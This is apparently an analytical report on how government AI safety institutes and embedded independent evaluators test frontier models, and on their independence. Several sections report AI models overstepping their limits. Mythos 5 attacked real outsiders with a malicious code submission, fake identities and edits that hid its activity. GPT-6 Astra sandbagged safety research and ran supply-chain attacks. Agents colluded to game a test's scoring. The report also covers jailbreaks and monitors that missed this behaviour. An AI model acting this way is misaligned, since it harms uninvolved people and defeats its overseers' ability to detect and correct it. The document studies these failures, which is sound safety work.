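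In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. They may have been describing the same arrangement, although the story does not name the office. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to examine than a formal one, because there may be no order that sets out what the White House can ask for or change.

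Cairncross's office asked developers to withhold models from British testers, and he helped stop the center's public reports. If he also manages the center's senior staff, one official has influence over who can test a model, how the American tests are run and whether the public hears about the results.

Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might politicise decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, and might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. The halt to public reports shows that the White House can stop the center from publishing its findings, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone has altered them.

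A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had led to the transfer, by showing that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. That aim is reasonable, because a test result is of little use if it stays in the Commerce Department while officials elsewhere decide how to respond to a new model, and under the June order several agencies need to work together.

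Others argue that being close to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It has at least one supporter in the White House, Kratsios, who has told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources. By November, however, its budget had not grown. Sizov reports that in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating the repair of software weaknesses, and did not name the center among the participating agencies.

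The center was never legally independent of the administration. Lutnick, a member of the president's cabinet, could already set its priorities and replace its director. But NIST has a long reputation for technical work, and Budd described its experts as a resource that the leading AI companies trust. Moving the center's leaders out of NIST makes the people who test models somewhat less independent, in practice, of the people who decide what the government wants from them.

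### Can a ministry that promotes AI also judge it?

Canada's institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, whose job includes helping Canadian companies grow. The department says the institute has also signed a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian developer Cohere on safety research and testing. If the institute found a serious fault in a Cohere model, the department would have to weigh the public's interest in knowing about it against the prospects of a company it wants to succeed.

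Researchers outside government propose the projects that Canada funds through CIFAR, which gives them some protection from government control over what they study. The projects include work on dialect bias in AI models, a subject close to the one that British ministers removed from their institute's list. However, these researchers are not testing unreleased frontier models, where a critical finding would do a company the most harm.

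Britain has moved its institute closer to the parts of government that promote AI. Under the July 2026 reorganisation, the Cabinet Office takes over the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to pursue growth and transform public services, and Leung advises it on security. If ministers have promised that a model will improve public services, a report that the model deceives its users will be awkward for the department that employs the testers.

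There is a case for keeping the two jobs together. A government that plans to use AI in tax offices and hospitals should want to know about faults before it buys. The officials who make those decisions also hear the institute's warnings sooner. This works as long as officials can delay a project over a bad test result without damaging their careers.

The United States once combined similar roles in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate bodies, partly because critics thought that promotion had weakened its safety work. The comparison is imperfect because none of the three AI institutes is a regulator, but an institute that only gives advice depends even more than a regulator does on people believing that it is honest.

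Cavanaugh and Camilleri would give the UK institute a further commercial role, helping British companies that test and certify AI become trusted providers. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that the role would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit. The role would also give the institute an interest in the success of firms that may be paid by AI developers.

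### Safeguards from other parts of government

Some public bodies whose findings can embarrass their own governments have legal protections that the AI institutes lack. One is Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. The law requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year and to lay its reports before Parliament. The finance minister needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its leaders, who serve fixed terms. It also has a legal right to the government information it needs, so it did not have to give up access to be independent.

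A fixed term makes it harder to remove a director four days into the job, but it is not enough by itself. In August 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, who had a four-year term, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. A term helps most when the law also limits the grounds for dismissal and courts enforce those limits.

A duty to publish would have made more difference to the American center. The law could require it to publish a summary of every evaluation within a set time, and allow the government to remove details that would help an attacker. Officials would then have to justify each omission and could not stop all the reports. Britain's air accident investigators work inside the transport department but have a legal duty to publish their final reports, so an institute could have this protection without leaving its ministry. The UK institute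 has no comparable duty. In November 2026 the prime minister's office published the institute's letter of warning within a day, but a different prime minister could choose not to publish such a letter.

Reporting to parliament lets a third group see the institute's work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The committee took evidence from witnesses and published its criticisms of the British system in November. However, the Cabinet Office is now responsible for the institute, and the committee's formal job is to examine a different department. For regular reporting to be useful, Parliament would have to make clear which committee oversees the institute and let some members see classified results.

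In the United States, Obernolte's bill would give the center a basis in law, making it harder for a future administration to abolish it. Whether it would also protect the director or the center's reports depends on what Congress writes into it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund outside evaluators. If several evaluators had secure funding and access to the same models, an order to one government office could no longer keep the results from the public.

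## What do government tests show that companies' own tests do not?

A developer has more material to work with than any institute, including early versions of its model and records of how the model behaves in tests and in use. After Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned a huge collection of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. An institute could not have run this search because it does not hold the transcripts.

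OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, such as attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and that the company's monitors mostly failed to detect this, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*. A short outside test could easily miss this behaviour. The UK institute had looked for similar behaviour in four older models, testing them as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two Claude models often refused to do the research, but an open refusal is much easier to detect than poor work that looks like an honest attempt.

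An institute's main advantage is that it can run the same test on competing companies' models. A developer can buy access to a rival's product, but the rival is unlikely to supply a version without safeguards or show the model's full reasoning. An institute can also use secret knowledge about weapons and hacking, and publish trends that no single company has the data to see. The UK institute (AISI) also tests companies' defences against their own models, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that leading developers use internally.

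### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI published its first overview of these trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. The report covers two years of tests on more than 30 models, the newest from October 2025. It combines question sets, long written tasks, hacking challenges, attacks on safeguards and studies of people using AI. Each model tried each task 10 times unless the institute stated otherwise.

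The results describe models that are now more than a year old:

| Subject | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% solved in early 2024 | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% solved in late 2023 | Over 40% solved |
| Simplified tasks related to a model copying itself | Under 5% solved in early 2023 | Over 60% solved |
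| Advice on failed laboratory experiments | Below human experts until mid-2024 | Almost 90% better than human experts |

The experts scored only 44% on the laboratory questions, so "almost 90% better" means a score a little above 80%. The copying tasks were much easier than their real equivalents, and the best models still struggled with the later steps.

In another study, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for a difficult biology procedure. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out.

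The institute's report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months or faster. The institute has since measured much faster growth. It had not listed a second edition of the report among its publications by late October 2026, so the current figures are in its later studies.

The findings on safeguards may be the most useful, because a company has little reason to publish a comparison in which it does badly. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get help with biological misuse from one leading system, but more than seven hours and a new method to get it from another released six months later.

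The fortyfold difference comes from two systems and the type of misuse that companies guard against most carefully. The UK government stressed this improvement in its press release, saying that "huge strides are being made", but the institute described progress as uneven and found that simple, widely known tricks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

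The institute did not name the two systems, and it said that the report was not meant to compare developers. A hospital choosing an AI supplier therefore learns that some products have much weaker safeguards than others, but not which ones. There are good reasons not to name the weakest product, because criminals would learn which one to use and its developer might stop cooperating. But the public then gets little of the benefit of testing rival products by the same method. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the findings also go to developers, security agencies and foreign governments, who may see more detail.

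### The July 2026 incident

In 2026 the UK institute published much more about named models, partly because one of its own tests went wrong. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which seven models attacked two simulated networks across 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, a model took action on the real internet against people or organisations unconnected to the test.

The staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. It submitted the code to a public project and created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute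 found no resulting harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute later told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and worked with it to contact affected users and remove what the model had left behind.

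The institute admitted several mistakes. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. Nobody monitored the runs as they happened. The instructions did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a configuration error led the model to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. That error does not fully explain what happened, because models also went beyond the task in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

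AISI had received a warning in April, when it put an AI agent in an isolated test environment to see what the agent could find out. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed some recent research activity.

Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, but the 122 runs were not independent, so it is hard to estimate from them how often the model would do so. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. A single bad run could therefore have led to several more.

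### Replaying the attack

The institute then investigated why the model had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) focused on whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. During the attack, it had called the people it was targeting "personas".

A model on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work, then continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They made up to 16 such changes. In some trials they let the model continue working for up to 50 steps, with another AI system simulating the internet so that nothing real could be harmed. In others they asked the model directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

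With about four changes, Mythos 5 wrote in more than half of trials that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked in every trial, even with all 16 changes. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack to the summary, it attacked in three of 25 trials (12%). With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

An honest mistake about the maintainer cannot explain these results, because the model could reach the right answer when asked but did not act on it while working on the task. The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's reasoning, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file.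 The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and think training that rewards finishing tasks may be the cause. They could not check, because they did not know how Anthropic had trained the model.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. But these trials began with an attack already planned, so they measured whether a model would continue an attack rather than start one.

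To test that, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They ran the models without the filters that developers use to block hacking. The table shows the results, along with the main reason found in each model's written reasoning for not carrying out an attack in the remaining runs.

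| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
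| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons for these rates also matter. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because it ran into or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same attitude might succeed. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working text, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs.

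A developer would struggle to make this kind of comparison, since it needed unfiltered versions of two competitors' models and access to their full reasoning. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, but must have supplied it by the time of this study.

### Anthropic's account of the same events

Both organisations had something to gain from blaming the other, because the institute would look less careless if the model was at fault, and Anthropic's product would look safer if the test was badly designed. Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), did focus on testing, calling for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents".

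By October Anthropic was writing directly about its model's conduct. It published its own assessment on the same day as the institute's findings, and acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions "which impacted real people and organizations". It also led with a less flattering figure, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, while the institute led with 10 of 122 runs by all the models. Both figures describe the same events, but Anthropic's gives the rate for Mythos 5 alone.

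Anthropic already had evidence from its own tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic recalls that on 30 July, five days before the institute disclosed its incident, it reported three cases of Claude models getting into real systems. In those cases, an outside company had connected the test to the internet by mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic, too, had found Mythos 5 biased towards concluding that its targets were simulated. Anthropic also concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it look justified.

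Anthropic already knew about this problem. The institute found it in a different setting, where it involved more deception of real people, and then showed that models from OpenAI had it as well.

Anthropic credits improved training for the newer Claude models' better results, while the institute thinks the models may simply have become better at recognising a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the institute's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that its alignment might be under test, while the newer Claude models considered this far more often.

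Both explanations could be partly true. Anthropic knows what it changed in training, but it sells the newer models and benefits if customers believe they are safer. The institute has no such interest but cannot see the training. Its more cautious conclusion fits the public evidence better, because a model with a low attack rate in situations it identifies as likely tests might attack more often in other situations.

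Agreement between the two accounts is also weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately, because they shared and discussed their findings. They agreed to let only a small number of researchers on each side read the uncensored transcripts. The institute has given the same material to METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review.

### What the institute changed

In its August report, UK AISI promised three main changes. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test rather than allow it by default, and would restrict which parts of the network a model could reach. New real-time monitoring could block actions outside the task. Staff would also check that each task had a legitimate solution, and would plan for the possibility that a model might exceed its instructions.

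On 1 October the institute published an update on the changes it had made and the remaining work. Anthropic's October assessment confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. The institute was also checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

Better isolation makes tests safer but can make them less informative. A model with no internet access cannot attack outsiders, but it may detect that its environment is incomplete and behave differently. The institute had this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

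### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

The institute tested GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of behaviour before OpenAI released it, this time with a simulated internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026) reports that the model went beyond its task more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Among other things, it invented identities and used them to deceive software developers.

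*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a slightly lower rate than the 32% in the October comparison. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The model's awareness of the simulation is a bigger problem. In 89% of runs in the later study, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in under 10%. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked because it had realized that nobody would be hurt.

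Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks were outside the model's instructions even in a simulation. They also note that some models have described real situations as simulated, as Mythos 5 did in July. A model that attacks whenever it believes the target is fake is dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong. The finding should therefore be taken seriously, but 32% is not an estimate of how often the model would attack real people. The tests also ran without OpenAI's filters, which exist partly to block such actions.

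OpenAI's customers could read about the problem before the institute's paper came out. On 4 September, Gooding (2026) reported for the security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that independent tests had found gaps in monitoring and had found the model exceeding its permitted scope. The article also gave the model's score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, as 100%. The institute's paper added a comparison with older models and a fuller description of the behaviour.

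OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the institute's simulated-network runs both concern what GPT-6 Astra can do when asked to break into a network. The supply-chain test measures what it does without being asked. A customer who leaves the model unsupervised on a long task needs to know both.

OpenAI evidently tests for such behaviour too, since it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went beyond what testers had asked. The institute's comparison does not include that model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was worse in this respect than the one OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier.

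### American tests of Chinese models

The US center's most detailed published comparisons cover Chinese models. In its first large report, published on 30 September 2025, the center compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The center downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the models on its own servers.

The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in safety were larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading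 Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

The report also served a commercial purpose. It found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, which may interest buyers but is unrelated to safety. Lutnick presented the findings as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The choice of subject was deliberate, since assessing foreign systems was one of the tasks he had given the center.

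The method may also have favoured the American models. Tests on downloaded weights leave out any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service, while a closed American model comes with whatever protections its developer applies. The comparison is still useful because many companies download DeepSeek's models and run them without extra filters, and one of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has public weights.

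The numbers can be right despite a commercial motive, and other researchers can check them by downloading the same models. The UK institute has less at stake in American sales, although Britain is a close ally. In July 2026 AISI and the US center published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. The White House had halted the center's own reports on models a month earlier, so the halt apparently still allowed a joint report on a Chinese one.

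The British institute also found that the gap was shrinking. In hacking, it measured a lag of four to seven months for the best open models, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. A body that only wanted to advertise American products would have little reason to publish that finding.

The more serious objection is that the center publishes so little about American models. A buyer can read how easily DeepSeek's safeguards failed in the center's tests, but cannot find an equally detailed report on each new model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even if the figures are all correct, they can leave the impression that only foreign models have serious faults.

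### How often the tests disagree

In published cases, government tests have mostly added to what companies reported, and sometimes confirmed it. The runs on the simulated network supported OpenAI's rating, and the investigation of Mythos 5 reached much the same diagnosis as Anthropic. The comparison of eight models and the findings on safeguards across companies were new.

No published government test has clearly disproved a developer's stated result. The closest case is the dispute over why newer Claude models behave better, where UK AISI says only that the evidence does not settle the matter. Companies have also found things that UK AISI had not. As of December 2025, UK AISI had not seen a model deliberately underperform in a test without being told to, but within a year OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was holding back on safety research.

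The lack of open contradictions between government and company results is not strong evidence that companies report their results accurately. If the UK institute tells a company about a problem before release, the company can fix it or correct its system card before outsiders could notice a disagreement. This is probably the best use of a bad result, but it leaves no public record. The institute also chooses what to publish, and the US center has published only a few of its more than 40 evaluations.

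Outsiders cannot calculate how often government and company tests disagree, because they don't see how many tests were run or which results led developers to fix a fault without announcing it. Each institute could publish yearly counts of the models it tested, the serious faults their developers had missed, and the faults that remained at release. It could do this without naming a model or describing an attack.

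## How does government testing compare with independent evaluators and academic research?

A government institute typically gets a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks. By contrast, six employees of the nonprofit METR have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026, while the company trains and uses its models. The industry calls them embedded evaluators. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), reports that Anthropic gave them company computers, office space and access to internal tools, at roughly the level of its own risk assessment team.

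Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares these outsiders to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, since bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot remove them.

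The METR team does not see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' design. A leak of design details could be damaging because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic thinks those details rarely matter for judging risk. The team's six members work separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

Anthropic cannot stop the team from publishing, but it can require the removal of information in a few agreed categories, such as details that would reveal confidential technology. Anthropic has the final say on what belongs in those categories, though METR may tell readers how much access it had and whether it thinks the removals were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less information, and those at the lowest of its three levels of access need its approval to publish.

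### What METR learned about Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The work took 11 weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

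They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index of scores on many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore stronger than that for a factor of two. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

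METR also checked Anthropic's public claims against a private version of the company's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version expressed more doubt, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

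The numerical difference is small, but readers of the public report could not have known how close the company's own estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No test of a finished model could have revealed this, because the question was about how the company does its research.

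The public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from these reports, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

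Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why transparency matters more in AI than in accounting. An accountant checks figures against established rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Experts therefore have to use their judgement, and other experts need to see the evidence to challenge that judgement. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

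### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before it had such close access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

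A further review, on 20 October, covered the risk that a model might act against the company's intentions. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. METR also doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading the private version of the report, it judged the monitoring system weaker than the public version suggested.

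The older terms allowed Anthropic to veto that review, but it let METR publish serious criticism without redactions. A harder test will come when an evaluator concludes that a risk is high, because the company will then have much more to lose.

### The Hugging Face break-in

METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

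OpenAI had already traced the attack to its own test, but METR explained to outsiders how the agents had worked together and why. A university could not have given that explanation without the company's records.

Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in models that deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the incident happened much earlier in development than outside tests usually take place, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. The risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to problems, which testers cannot learn from the model alone.

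Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the timing of most institute testing supports it, because the tests happen shortly before release, when a company may have been using the model internally for months. An outside test can still reveal the same tendency, as the UK institute discovered that month when its own agents attacked real people and organisations.

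### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has a narrower task than METR's team has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team will check whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

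METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans to test the company's monitoring again. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found several new weaknesses in that monitoring in three weeks.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

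Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

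Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing important information it hears from an OpenAI employee unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm a point, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The agreements are too recent to judge by their results, as Transluce's staff were due to start only in early December.

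### Who pays and who chooses

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Transluce has similar terms with OpenAI, which covers Transluce's computing costs. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, around seven times the US center's annual budget, although the money may have to last several years.

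Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture for evaluation work. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from government in the long run, but neither source exists yet. A commercial evaluator that depends on such contracts has a reason to please the customer.

Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to invite it. A company can choose evaluators who share its view of the risks and decline to renew agreements with troublesome ones. METR's critical reviews suggest that this power has not silenced it, but outsiders cannot tell how a company chose its evaluators.

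In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

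The criticism of METR's social ties is fair, and readers cannot easily judge how much those ties affect its work. But METR has already acted as a check, in the sense of finding mistakes and publishing them. It cannot force Anthropic to respond, but neither can a government institute without legal powers.

Independent evaluators are limited by their small size. Someone at METR, quoted in *The situation we are in*, calls it and similar organisations "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. They struggle to build tests fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR can hire more people with its new funding, but it competes with developers and government institutes for the same specialists.

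Small organisations may also find it harder to protect secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a login key for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The UK institute can get help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is an advantage when a foreign intelligence service may want what testers know.

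### A clearinghouse for evaluators

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse to stop developers from choosing and directly paying their own auditors. It would accredit auditing organisations that meet minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay a fee into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would assign their auditors.

The federation wants private auditors to do the testing because it expects federal agencies to become less independent. It says two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have put new limits on agencies' independence and expertise. Under its plan, government would oversee the auditors rather than carry out every test.

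This would solve the payment problem well. An auditor could criticise a company without losing that company's fee, and a new evaluator could find work without first building contacts at a developer.

But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so political appointees could influence its choices too. A long fixed term for its head and published rules for assigning work would help. Payment is optional, so developers could also leave if they disliked the auditors they were assigned. Congress could prevent that by making the fee compulsory, but that would create a regulatory scheme rather than a voluntary market.

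The shortage of qualified evaluators may be a greater obstacle at first. Choosing evaluators neutrally makes little difference if only two organisations can do the work. Accreditation also requires some agreement on what good work looks like, and as Cotra points out, the methods are still unsettled. An early standard should probably cover conflicts of interest, security and honest reporting of limits, but allow the tests to change.

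### What academics can do

Academic researchers can choose their questions without a developer's permission. They can study dialect bias, the effects of chatbots on children or the influence of AI on elections, even if ministers consider these subjects outside an institute's remit. Canada's institute funds some work of this kind. Academics usually publish their methods, and other specialists review the papers before a journal or conference accepts them.

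Open methods let others find mistakes. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A test is difficult to repeat if the evidence is inside a company, or if the developer withdraws the model, which can happen before a journal publishes the original result.

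Academics have the fullest access to models whose weights anyone can download. The best of these are only months behind the best closed models, so research on them can be fairly current, but it cannot show how a particular closed model behaves.

Computing costs limit academics more than they limit other testers. Running a full set of the UK institute's long hacking tests on one model costs roughly $41,000 at late-2026 prices, which would be a large part of many university grants. Academics can run fewer or shorter attempts, but such tests underestimate what recent models can do.

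Publication is also slow. Researchers often save months by posting a paper online before peer review, but readers then lose the check that is supposed to make academic work more reliable.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) shows that careful research is valuable but slow. The study tested whether AI helps people without laboratory experience do difficult, hands-on biological work. Most earlier tests had only asked models questions or had people write plans.

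Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled the laboratory work of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which participants had AI.

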